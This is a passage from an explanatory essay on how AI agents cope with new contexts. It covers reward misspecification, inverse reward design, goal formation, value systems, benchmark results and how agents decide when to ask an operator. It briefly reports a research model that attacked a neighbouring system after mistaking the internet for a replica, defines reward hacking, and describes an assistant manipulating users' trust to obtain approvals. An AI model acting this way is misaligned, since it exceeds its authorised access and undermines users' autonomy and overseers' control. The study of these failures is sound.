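Here V is the expected reward of a policy. An adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The robot that always drives to the station has a regret of 0 when the nurse is there and 1 when the nurse is away. The adversary would therefore choose only journeys where the nurse is away, and the robot would have to learn to look for a nurse. An agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward, whatever mix of levels it meets later.

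That guarantee assumes the agent can observe which level it is in. In the exclusive-or game, an agent that doesn't know the context has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two contexts, so a weaker bound applies.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In a game where cheese usually lies in one corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. The most capable version succeeded in every game at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

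In that version, a program solved each maze to find the highest achievable reward. A real robot's developers would lack such a program, so the adversary would have to estimate the highest reward from the agent's past results. When the adversary used these estimates in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the method did worse than random sampling. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely scored well in them by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

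The method also requires that developers can produce distinguishing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. If a simulator can't move the nurses, the adversary can't choose a journey without a nurse. A designer who never imagined such a journey may also have written the wrong reward for it.

### The stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues address this second difficulty by treating the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. The designer chose it with certain contexts in mind, so it may reveal little about what the designer would want elsewhere. If R̃ is the stated reward and R the intended one, Bayes' rule gives

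P(R | R̃, tested contexts) ∝ P(R̃ | R, tested contexts) · P(R)

The first factor on the right requires a model of the designer. A natural choice is to assume that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in the contexts they test:

P(R̃ | R, tested contexts) ∝ exp(β · V_R(π_R̃))

Here π_R̃ is the best policy for the stated reward, V_R is its score on the intended reward in the tested contexts, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well.

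Suppose a shortcut saves the delivery robot 5 points but crosses an area that the stated reward does not mention. Crossing it costs either 0 or 100. If the probability of the high cost is p, the shortcut is worth

5 − 100p

so it pays only if p is below 5%. A robot that takes the stated reward literally assumes that the cost is 0 and drives through. But if no test journey went near the area, its cost had no effect on the behaviour the designer saw, and the designer would have written the same reward in either case. The stated reward is then no evidence about the cost. If the robot started with p at 50%, it stays there, and the shortcut has an expected value of −45.

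Now suppose that the test journeys did cross the area. A designer who wanted the robot to avoid it would probably have noticed the problem and added a penalty. If such a designer would forget the penalty 2% of the time, the probability of the high cost falls to

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 2%

and the robot takes the shortcut. The same stated reward thus leads to different actions depending on what the developers tested, which gives them another reason to record their tests accurately.

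The exact calculation scales badly. The ∝ in the designer model stands for a normalizing sum over every reward the designer could have stated, and computing it requires finding the best policy for each one. With ten features and five possible weights for each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rewards. Developers can approximate the sum with a sample, but sampling doesn't make up for a missing feature. If the robot's model has no feature for "reserved for stretchers", the robot can't represent uncertainty about how bad it is to drive there.

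How cautious the robot becomes depends on how it uses the probabilities. A robot that plans for the worst possible reward refuses the shortcut whenever p is above zero. A robot that maximises expected reward is less strict, but small risks add up in an unfamiliar place. If a route crosses ten unmentioned areas, each with a 1% chance of a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 10, and the robot will not take the route to gain 5. Every route through the emergency department may have this problem, in which case the robot will stand still unless its reward also includes a penalty for delivering blood late.

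In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) reduce uncertainty about the intended reward by asking the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should reveal the most. They report that this substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments. The reward functions being compared can be simple weighted sums, which people can interpret, even if the intended reward is more complicated.

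The 2024 survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes inverse reward design as eliminating reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward in ways its designer did not want. This claim is too strong because the result depends on the list of features and the model of the designer. A better estimate of the reward also does not ensure that a trained network will pursue it, since the CoinRun agent had the correct reward and still learned to run to the right.

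### Agents that form new goals

Sometimes the reward is clear but the current goal has become pointless or impossible. Goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described in 2010, is a design for agents that then set themselves new goals. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Notice a discrepancy between the state it expected and the one it observes.
2. Find an explanation for the discrepancy.
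3. Form a goal that suits the explanation.
4. Decide whether the new goal replaces the old ones, goes ahead of them or waits.

The delivery robot expects a nurse at the station and finds nobody. If the nurse is on a break, the robot should wait. If the nurses have gone to the emergency department, it might take the medicines there or return them to the pharmacy. The observation is the same in both cases, so a wrong explanation can give the robot the wrong goal even if it carries out the other steps perfectly.

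Babli, Onaindia and Marzal (2019), in *Extending planning knowledge using ontologies for goal opportunities*, describe how an agent could form goals about kinds of things that its designers never listed. Their example program plans a day of sightseeing. It compares the facts it observes with the facts it expected and collects those that appear in only one set. It then removes the facts that indicate a failure, and the rest may be opportunities for new goals.

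During the tour, a phone notification announces a small Picasso exhibition nearby. The program has information about churches and aquariums but not art exhibitions, so it searches online ontologies, which are structured vocabularies that classify things by kind. If they classify an exhibition as a kind of attraction, like an aquarium, the program adds visiting the exhibition as a candidate goal. A planner then checks whether the tourist can visit the exhibition and still achieve all the original goals, aiming for a plan that scores better than the old one.

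This check protects the original goals, but the agent still bases the new goal on a similarity between categories. For example, a hospital robot's ontology might list both used needles and medicines as medical supplies. If the robot has the goal of delivering medicines to wards, it could then form the goal of delivering the needles too, even though its ontology and plan are both correct.

*Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (Ghanadbashi, 2024) combines ontologies with reinforcement learning so that agents can change their goals or generate new ones in unforeseen situations. The thesis covers traffic signals, computing tasks, factory schedules and heating, and reports better performance than standard learning algorithms. One measure for traffic signals was average waiting time. A shorter wait is good evidence that a new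 goal was useful if people still want shorter waits, but weaker evidence if they want something else, such as a clear road for ambulances.

The main risk of letting an agent form its own goals is that nobody has tested them. They may also lead to actions that the agent's constraints do not cover. Although nobody designed it to, the internal research model in Anthropic's incidents went through similar steps when it mistook the internet for a replica and attacked a neighbouring system.

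An agent can screen the goals it proposes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets while they plan, with an estimator that can reject misgeneralised ones. The estimator must also work in the new context, because it judges whether and how the agent could reach a target. A reachable target may still be unwanted, so operators could treat new goals the way Shi and colleagues treat new permissions. The robot could decide by itself to wait or return to its base, but it would need approval for a new destination or kind of cargo.

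### When the terms of the goal stop fitting

A goal can also contain a term that no longer refers to anything. The robot's instructions are to take each item to the patient's ward, but during the incident, patients lie on trolleys in corridors and have no ward. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, following a 2011 paper by de Blanc. The agent needs new terms to describe the world, and its goal is undefined in those terms. Even if the robot knows where each trolley is, it still has to decide what "the patient's ward" should now mean.

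Stuart Armstrong uses the term model splintering for changes so large that previously valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. His proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, extends the concepts an agent learned in training to the new environment. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE, a concept extrapolation algorithm, on the game that Langosco and colleagues had used.

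ACE first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels without receiving any reward, with the coin in random places, and compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person could choose the correct hypothesis by looking at a typical winning image for each, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

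| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Trained in the usual way | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, correct hypothesis selected | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues measure improvement from that baseline and report that their best agent improved more than four times as much as one trained the usual way (16.20 percentage points against 3.63). Its success rate was therefore about 13 percentage points higher, but it still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. They don't report results for an agent trained with the true reward on levels like these, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the difficulty of the levels.

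They also say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the version that averages the hypotheses, but the 71.70% result required somebody to identify the right hypothesis. Both versions also explored the new levels before their test, and a robot can't explore a major incident in advance. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect how ACE forms its hypotheses, and Armstrong works for a company, Aligned AI.

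Averaging works in CoinRun partly because the agent can often get the coin and reach the end in the same level. The robot has only one dose of medicine, so if "the patient's ward" could mean either the ward where the patient used to be or the trolley where the patient is now, it can't deliver to both. If the two meanings are equally likely, both choices have the same average score, so averaging can't decide between them. A person could settle the question with one answer, but only if the right meaning is among the options. Neither option would be right if, for example, the emergency team had already given the patient a dose from its own stock and wanted the robot to take this one back to the pharmacy.

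### Selecting objectives by context

Language-model agents usually have several objectives at once, and their relative importance depends on the request. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that many failures of such systems come from selecting the wrong objective rather than from a lack of skill. They propose that a system determine which objectives apply before it optimises anything. A component called a router maps the context to

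- the objectives that are active
- the constraints that are active
- the people whose interests count
- how certain the system must be
- when it must ask for confirmation or hand over to a person

The system then discards every action that violates an active constraint and chooses the remaining action that scores best on the other objectives. Asking a question, refusing and handing over to a person all count as actions, so the system can choose them when the facts are unclear or no other action is allowed.

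On an ordinary evening, the hospital's ordering agent might weigh price against delivery time. During a major incident, the router could drop price from the objectives, add the needs of other hospitals that use the same blood supplier, and require a pharmacist to confirm large orders.

Zhou and colleagues prove one result about why a fixed weighting of objectives is not enough. Let L(a, c) be the list of scores that action a receives in context c, and let w be the weights, so that the total is

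s(a, c) = w · L(a, c)

Suppose an agent can drive through the stretcher corridor or go round it, and each route gets the same scores for speed and battery use during an incident as on an ordinary evening. With any fixed weights, the two routes then rank the same way in both contexts. But driving through is right on an ordinary evening and wrong during an incident, so the ranking must be wrong in at least one context.

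The proof by Zhou and colleagues supports representing the context, but it doesn't show that an agent needs several separate objectives. The weighted sum fails because its inputs leave out the context, just as a policy fails in the exclusive-or game when it isn't given the context. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate if its inputs include the relevant parts of the context.

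Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. The position paper contains no experiments and outlines a system without giving a complete algorithm. Zhou and colleagues suggest using paired test cases to check both whether a system activates the right objectives and whether it acts correctly.

They also warn that a router may work well on familiar categories but fail on new tasks or ambiguous requests, where a deployed agent needs it most. If the router classifies the incident as an ordinary evening, the ordering agent will save money while the emergency department waits for blood, and the later steps will have no basis for flagging the error. The opposite error would make pharmacists confirm orders unnecessarily. Developers can reduce the first risk by giving the router an output for contexts that match none of its categories, so that the agent then asks a person which objectives apply.

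## Representing value systems and how they apply in a context

An agent that knows its objective and constraints may still have several permitted actions to choose from, and people will judge its choice by values such as promptness, privacy and safety. To take these into account, the agent needs a value system.

### The parts of a value system

Research on multi-agent systems, in which programs act on behalf of different people, has produced formal accounts of the values, of their ordering and of what each one requires in a context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of labels, such as "efficiency" and "sustainability". Each label gets its meaning from an alignment function A, which gives every option e a number for how well it serves the value. Together, the functions for m values form the grounding:

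G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), …, Aₘ(e))

An aggregation function f combines these numbers into one score for each option, and the value system is the resulting ranking of the options. For the driver who preferred the highway, f doubled the efficiency score and added the sustainability score. The effect of a weight depends on the units. If the delivery robot measures delays in seconds instead of minutes, the same weight makes promptness count 60 times as much.

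A change of context can alter the labels, the grounding or f. During a major incident, the hospital might add a label for fairness towards other hospitals that need the same blood. It might decide that a curtain protects a patient's privacy well enough on a quiet ward but not in a crowded corridor. Or it might give promptness more weight.

*A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) concentrates on grounding values in properties that a program can check. It arranges values in a taxonomy, with general concepts at the top and these properties at the bottom. In a community whose members help one another, for example, fairness could mean that nobody asks for more help than they have volunteered. For the robot, privacy could branch into "no stranger hears the patient's name" and "no stranger sees the label on the medicine". A new context may need a different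 branch under the same concept. If a concept has no checkable property for the current context, the agent cannot yet apply it, but a program can detect this gap.

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* marks each action directly as promoting or demoting a value. A shortcut through a neighbour's garden demotes the neighbour's privacy, and crossing a road away from the crosswalk demotes the walker's own safety. These marks are easy to write, but they do not record how much an action promotes or demotes a value. A path along the garden fence and one past the bedroom window would get the same mark, even though the second intrudes more on the neighbour's privacy.

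### When only the ranking changes

Suppose the robot has to bring blood to a patient in the emergency department. It measures promptness by the minutes until delivery, privacy by the number of strangers who hear the patient's name, and safety by the chance of a collision. These measures are the same on an ordinary evening and during a major incident.

| Option | Minutes | Strangers who hear the name | Chance of a collision |
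|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then call out the name | 2 | 10 | 1% |
| Drive normally, then call out the name | 4 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Drive normally, then wait for a nurse to scan the wristband | 9 | 0 | 0.01% |

On an ordinary evening, the hospital ranks safety first, privacy second and promptness third. Safety rules out hurrying, and privacy then favours using the wristband over calling out the name. During the incident, promptness moves ahead of privacy, so the robot calls out the name. It still drives normally because safety rules out hurrying.

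Weights can give a different result. Suppose the robot adds 1 penalty point per minute, 1 per stranger and 8 per percentage point of collision risk, and the hospital raises the penalty per minute to 5 during the incident.

| Option | Penalty on an ordinary evening | Penalty during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then call out the name | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| Drive normally, then call out the name | 14.1 | 30.1 |
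| Drive normally, then wait for a nurse | 9.1 | 45.1 |

Hurrying has the lowest penalty during the incident. Raising only the weight of promptness reduced the relative weight of safety, although nobody decided that safety should matter less. The penalty for collision risk would have to be above 10.1 points to prevent this, and tests on ordinary evenings would not reveal the problem.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects to weighted sums because a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. It recommends strict priorities or constraints where a value must not be traded off against others. It also points out that some compromises can never rank first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. For example, suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on promptness and privacy. With weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always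 scores 0.45, while one of the extreme options always scores at least 0.5. The compromise therefore never wins, even if most people would prefer it.

Strict rankings have the opposite weakness, because a lower value matters only when the options tie on every higher one. If waiting for the nurse raised the collision risk from 0.01% to 0.0101%, the robot would call out the name on an ordinary evening. Its makers could treat all risks below 0.1% as equal, but they would have to check that this threshold also suits the emergency department.

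### From values to rules

A hospital can also use a value system to choose the rules, or norms, for a context. Serramia and colleagues, whose work Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues summarise, select the set of norms that best fits an ordered list of values. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) shows one way to calculate this fit. Each value gets a utility that respects the order, a norm's score is the total utility of the values it supports, and a set's score is the sum of its norms' scores.

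The order of the values alone does not determine the utilities. If safety counts 3, promptness 2 and privacy 1, a speed limit that supports safety scores 3, while a set of three other norms, one for promptness and two for privacy, scores 4. If safety counts 10 instead, the speed limit scores higher than the set, although the order is the same.

In that calculation, a norm supports a value if its purpose is to serve the value. Montes and Sierra instead judge norms by the outcomes they permit. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also considers effects. It models norms as changes to what can happen in a world and, for each value, rates the difference between two states from −1 to 1. Outcomes are the better guide when the context changes. For example, a rule that robots keep to the left is still intended for safety when staff have parked stretchers along the left-hand wall, but following it may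 now cause collisions.

### Asking people which values matter

All these calculations start from a list of values. General lists exist, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, but not every value on them matters in every context. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) note in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that someone who generally ranks freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

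Their method, Axies, extracts a list from what people have written about a particular context. It has two stages:

1. Each member of a small group reads opinions one at a time and records the values behind them, with a name and keywords for each. A program always picks the opinion least like those the group has already seen and the values that the reader has already recorded.
2. The group merges its lists and states what holding each value means in that context.

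The program's choice of opinions matters because nobody could read them all. One of Liscio and colleagues' two collections contained about 60,000 opinions from a Dutch consultation on relaxing Covid-19 restrictions. The resulting values included mental health, with keywords such as "loneliness" and "stress".

Six people in two groups produced lists of values for Covid-19 measures and for energy policy. Two policy experts and 72 online workers compared these lists with Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues report that the Axies values were more specific to the context and more suitable for labelling opinions, and that the lists did not depend on which group had made them. This is encouraging, but it covers only two contexts, both long debated in public. A context that is new to everyone has no such collection of opinions, but the hospital could start one by running an emergency drill with the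 robot and asking staff and patients to write down what bothered them.

A list of value names still has to be grounded in something observable. Noriega and Plaza's *Four Settings and a Proposal* describes a design process in which the people affected first agree on labels for the values and then turn them into an ordered list of ends with observable features. For traffic safety, these features could be the number, type and severity of accidents.

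### Learning values from choices

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding and the weights from data instead, in two steps. Experts first compare options by one value at a time, for example which of two routes is more sustainable, and an algorithm fits an alignment function to their answers. A second algorithm takes the options a particular person chooses and searches for weights that would produce the same choices.

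The driver's choice shows how much, and how little, one observation reveals. Compared with the city route, the highway scored 0.3 lower on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability. If the weights are w_e and w_s, choosing the highway implies that

0.3 · w_e < 0.8 · w_s, or w_e / w_s < 2.67

So the driver may care twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, or equally about both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat two sets of weights as equivalent if they produce the same ranking of all the options under study. That ranking is enough to predict choices among those options.

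Weights that predict the same choice in one context can predict different choices in a new one. Suppose two new routes score (−1.0, −3.0) and (−2.0, −1.5), with efficiency listed first. A driver who counts efficiency double gets totals of −5.0 and −5.5 and takes the first route, while a driver who weighs both scores equally gets −4.0 and −3.5 and takes the second. An agent that learned only from the old choice cannot tell which driver it is serving, so it should store the range of weights that fit that choice rather than a single set.

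The method also assumes that people choose rationally, that their weights combine by addition, and that everyone agrees on what each value means. The last assumption is more plausible within one ward than across a city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. For example, if the fastest route is usually also the cleanest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices which of the two values mattered.

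*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extend this approach from individuals to societies, whose members may weigh the same values differently. Averaging their weights can misrepresent them. For example, if patients give privacy a weight of 0.8 and staff give it 0.2, an agent that uses 0.5 represents neither group accurately.

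### Written principles

Developers of language models also describe values in prose. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain in *CONTEXTADAPT* (2026), the constitutional approach relies on high-level principles, such as respect for users' autonomy, instead of specifying an action for every situation. The model has to judge what a principle requires in each context.

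A principle can apply in contexts its writers never considered. For example, "respect patients' privacy" covers an emergency department even if its writers never thought of one. But a principle may not settle which value takes priority. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. The model then learns some weighting of the two in training, and nobody can read that weighting directly.

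In a hospital example from Bao and colleagues, a compliance officer asks a model for a quick briefing for the board because a contractor may have leaked a spreadsheet. A fast response would help, but the briefing could expose patients' data, and the model has no information about whether the officer is allowed to see that data or what has already leaked. The researchers tested four models on 91 invented prompts with difficulties of this kind. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses identified the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2% including partly suitable responses. The prompts were chosen to expose such failures, so these figures do not apply to ordinary requests.

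### One value in four professions

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested a narrower skill: whether models apply a single value correctly in different professions. Their benchmark, ContextAdapt, covers honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They took the correct answers from 24 professional codes and similar documents, which differ considerably. This is a simplified version of their entries for confidentiality:

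| Profession | What the duty protects | When it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient's information | Foreseeable serious harm, a legal duty or the patient's consent |
| Law | The client's information | Mainly to prevent death, serious injury or a crime that uses the lawyer's services |
| Finance | The client's and the employer's information | Suspicious transactions, or serious wrongdoing that internal reports have not resolved |
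| National security | Sources, methods and secret material | Authorised disclosure, or reports of unlawful conduct, through internal channels first |

Twelve models answered each of 107 scenarios ten times. Eighty scenarios tested a profession's default rule, 24 tested its exceptions, and 3 were too contested to score. On average, 95.9% of the recommended actions agreed with the documents, with partial agreement counted as half.

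This average is weak evidence that the models adapt, because the professions often require the same action. In one set of scenarios, somebody asks a direct question with an unwelcome true answer. The doctor, the solicitor, the financial adviser and the intelligence officer should all answer candidly, so a model that is always candid gets full marks. The exceptions are a better test, and the models did well on those too. In 3.5% of the relevant responses they missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they claimed one that did not apply.

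The models' justifications varied much more. On average, 46.1% of them used the right professional rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest share, at 76.9%, and Gemma 2 27B had the lowest, at 25.6%. Most other justifications appealed to a general principle such as honesty, and few used another profession's rule. The models had no instruction to cite a rule, so some may have left out the right one even though they could have given it.

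### When higher stakes change the answer

In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi changed features of a scenario that should not affect the answer. Naming the profession rather than leaving the model to infer it made little difference (89.1% versus 88.1% of responses were appropriate). Changing the stakes made a larger difference, even though both versions stayed on the same side of any threshold in the professional rule.

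| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| All models and scenarios | 83.4% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B on honesty in medicine | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B on confidentiality in medicine | 92.5% | 30.0% |

A doctor's duty to be open with a patient is the same for minor matters as for serious ones, but Llama 3.1 70B almost always failed to follow it when little was at stake. On confidentiality, by contrast, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. The models disclosed more as the stakes rose, which helped them meet the duty to inform patients but also led them to reveal secrets they should have kept. During a major incident, an agent with this tendency might give a patient's details to relatives or reporters, even though the hospital had not relaxed its rules.

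The figures for single models are based on few situations. The second experiment varied 18 basic scenarios across 12 combinations of value and profession, an average of 1.5 scenarios per combination. The 8.8% figure is therefore good evidence that such a failure can happen, but not of how often it happens in medicine generally.

The scores also depend on three language models that acted as judges, all of which were among the 12 under test. GPT-5.6 Luna and Command A agreed on 90.7% of the actions in the main experiment. But almost all actions were appropriate, so two judges with the same habits would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

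(0.907 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.40

They agreed less on the justifications. GPT-5.6 Luna found the right professional rule in 50.6% of the responses, and Command A found it in only 28.9%. The judges ranked the models in similar orders, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The overall effect of the stakes is fairly robust, at 9 to 11 percentage points depending on the judge. The result for secrets that belong to an institution did not hold up. The panel found a gap of 78 points between high and low stakes, while GPT-5.6 Luna alone found almost none.

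No professional checked the reference answers, and agreement among the judges would not reveal errors in them. Each scenario isolates one value, and the instructions barred the models from refusing or passing the decision back. This design may help explain why the models look so much better here than in the pilot by Bao and colleagues, where asking for missing information was often the right response. A model that does well on ContextAdapt may still fail when values conflict or important facts are missing.

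### Whether values change or only their application

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat honesty as one value that different professions apply differently. Others doubt that a value can stay the same across such different contexts. Noriega and Plaza adopt a definition by Schwartz that partly fits both views, in which values transcend particular situations but their order of importance depends on the context.

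*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) describes values as broad ends and norms as suitable conduct in particular settings. A robot that reads out names at the bedside but not in a crowded room follows a different norm in each place to serve the same value. This distinction is an argument for giving an agent a stable core, since it could keep a fixed list of values and learn only how to apply them in each new context.

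*Values in the Wild* (2025) seems to offer only limited support for this view. The study found 3,307 different values expressed by Anthropic's model Claude in real conversations, and grouped them into a hierarchy with five broad domains at the top and more context-specific values further down. Every value on Schwartz's list seemed to have a counterpart. But domains as broad as "practical" and "social" could include almost any new value, so their stability is weak evidence for the view. The study also measured what an AI model expressed, which may differ from what people value.

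Spizzirri argues that no fixed description of values will keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned, for three reasons:

- Data about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. A choice may come from conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the data look the same.
- Some values have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to find.
- A widely used AI system changes the world for which its developers defined the values, and the definitions then stop fitting.

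Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, developers can avoid choosing weights in advance by keeping several separate objectives, but the meaning of those objectives may change.

The first two reasons also count against any alternative. Spizzirri instead proposes an "open" specification, in which the agent keeps revising its values and concepts through contact with people. Spizzirri accepts that this would not derive an "ought" from an "is" either, and that the agent would still have to choose between values whenever it acts. The argument for letting an agent's values change therefore rests mainly on the third reason.

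In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it does anything important. Over months of use, the system's optimisation cultivates the user's trust, and the user approves things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets approval, but that approval no longer protects the user's autonomy. In Spizzirri's view, consent now has two meanings that the original definition does not distinguish.

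A defender of the stable core can reply that the example depends on a value that has not changed. We object to the cultivated approval because people should make up their own minds without manipulation, which was the reason for asking for their consent. In the terms of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the alignment function failed, but the label did not. Spizzirri could answer that the assistant acts on the function, so an unchanged label does not protect anybody. Both points seem right. The example shows that a fixed measure can fail, but not that the value behind it has changed.

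Developers could also update the measure regularly. Spizzirri replies that the agent pursues a fixed target between updates, and that the new data still use the old concepts. These problems are serious for a system that changes society faster than its developers can revise its values. They matter less for tools with a limited task and outside supervision, for which Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate. The delivery robot is such a tool, and its makers can revise its privacy rules after each drill.

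Spizzirri concedes that with an open specification, the agent's values could drift away from people's, others could manipulate the process, and the result would be at least as hard to check as a fixed specification, but still considers these risks more manageable because people can observe how values develop and intervene, as they do with children. But adults judge a child's development by standards that the child does not control. If an assistant revises its idea of consent by talking to users who have come to trust it too much, somebody needs an independent standard to recognise the mistake. Spizzirri leaves open whether such oversight would itself become a fixed specification, and plans to test a system of this kind in later work.

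*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for a middle position, in which developers should take a stance on how to structure values, or on what values are about, instead of accepting every preference or statement as a value. They could then keep the form of each entry fixed and leave its content open to revision. The reference table for ContextAdapt already has a suitable form. For each value and profession, it records the default rule, whom or what the rule protects, and when the rule can be overridden.

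To decide whether a value has changed or only its application, one can ask in each case whether the new behaviour follows from the old purpose and the new facts. The robot's silence in a crowded room is only a new application, because privacy on the ward was already meant to keep strangers from learning who is receiving treatment. The rule for intelligence officers does not follow from the doctor's rule, because it protects an institution's secrets rather than a patient. It is probably clearer to treat the two rules as serving different values that share the name "confidentiality".

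This distinction affects what an agent can work out for itself. An agent whose record contains only the rule "read out the patient's name before handing over the medicine" has no basis for staying silent in a crowded room, but it can derive that behaviour if the record also contains the purpose. If the agent moves to a context where confidentiality protects something else, somebody has to tell it about the difference.

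## Choosing what to do while the context is uncertain

Until somebody tells an agent which rules, goals and values apply in a new context, it still has to do something. Say the delivery robot is carrying blood and reaches the stretcher corridor during the major incident, unsure whether the corridor is reserved. It can

- continue, by driving through
- continue with reversible actions only, such as driving up to the entrance without going in
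- ask an operator
- use a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour such as returning to the pharmacy
- stop and wait for a porter to collect the blood

### The option with the lowest expected cost

A simple rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm, measured here in minutes of delay. There is a 10% chance that the corridor is reserved, in which case driving through it would do as much harm as 200 minutes of delay. Stopping does as much harm as 12 minutes of delay. An operator takes 3 minutes to answer, and each minute of waiting counts as one minute of delay.

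- continuing: 0.1 × 200 = 20
- stopping: 12
- asking: 3 × 1 = 3

The robot should ask. It will still have to stop if it learns that the corridor is reserved, which adds 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 to the expected loss from asking. That brings the total to 4.2, which is still the lowest of the options.

With the same numbers, if p is the probability that the corridor is reserved, the expected loss is 200p for continuing, 12 for stopping and 3 + 12p for asking. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 1.6% and 75%. The robot should drive through if p is below that range and stop without asking if p is above it.

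The robot can estimate p from a detector's alarm, from a dispatcher's message or, as in inverse reward design, from what its designers left out of the reward. An alarm alone may leave p near 2%, because most alarms are false when new contexts are rare. The expected loss is then 3.24 for asking and 4 for continuing, so asking is only slightly better.

The calculation assumes that the operator checks before answering. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts. An operator who approves every request adds the delay without reducing the risk, so the total loss from asking is 3 (delay) + 20 (risk) = 23, which is worse than not asking.

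### When every agent asks at once

Now suppose that 30 robots ask the same operator at the same moment. The operator answers one request every 3 minutes, so the first robot waits 3 minutes and the last waits 90. The mean wait is

(3 + 90) / 2 = 46.5 minutes

On average, asking now leads to a much larger loss than stopping or continuing. The best plan for robots that decide separately is for the first three to ask and the other 27 to stop. The total loss is then about 346, compared with 360 if all of them stop and 1,431 if all of them ask. Each robot has to know how long the queue is to follow this plan, because a robot that assumes the usual 3-minute wait will join the queue.

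A context change is likely to cause such a queue because it affects many agents at once. A broken wheel leads to one request, but a declared incident can lead to 30 requests about the same corridor. The risks are also linked, so if all 30 robots drive through, there is a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of harm worth 6,000.

The link also means that one answer can serve every robot. If the operator answers once and the system sends the answer to all of them, each robot waits 3 minutes and the total falls to 126. This works only if the question is about the context ("is this corridor reserved?") rather than one robot's journey.

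It also helps if the robot can do other, reversible errands while it waits. Each minute of waiting might then carry a penalty of 0.2 instead of 1. The penalty for the mean wait in the full queue would be 9.3, and the total for asking would be 10.5, which is again less than the penalty for stopping.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

A queue of this kind formed in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis froze mid-ride, and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

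Waymo gives its own account of the power cut, which affected nearly a third of the city, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally ask for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Their requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some of the answers, which added to the congestion.

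A dark traffic light was thus a familiar context for each car. The new condition was the number of cars requesting confirmation at once, which a record of situations tested for a single car would not include. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

The company did not publish the number of requests or the waiting times, but a made-up example shows how suddenly a backlog can grow. Ten operators who each need a minute per request can answer 600 an hour. If 900 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits an hour. At 550 an hour, there would be hardly any delay.

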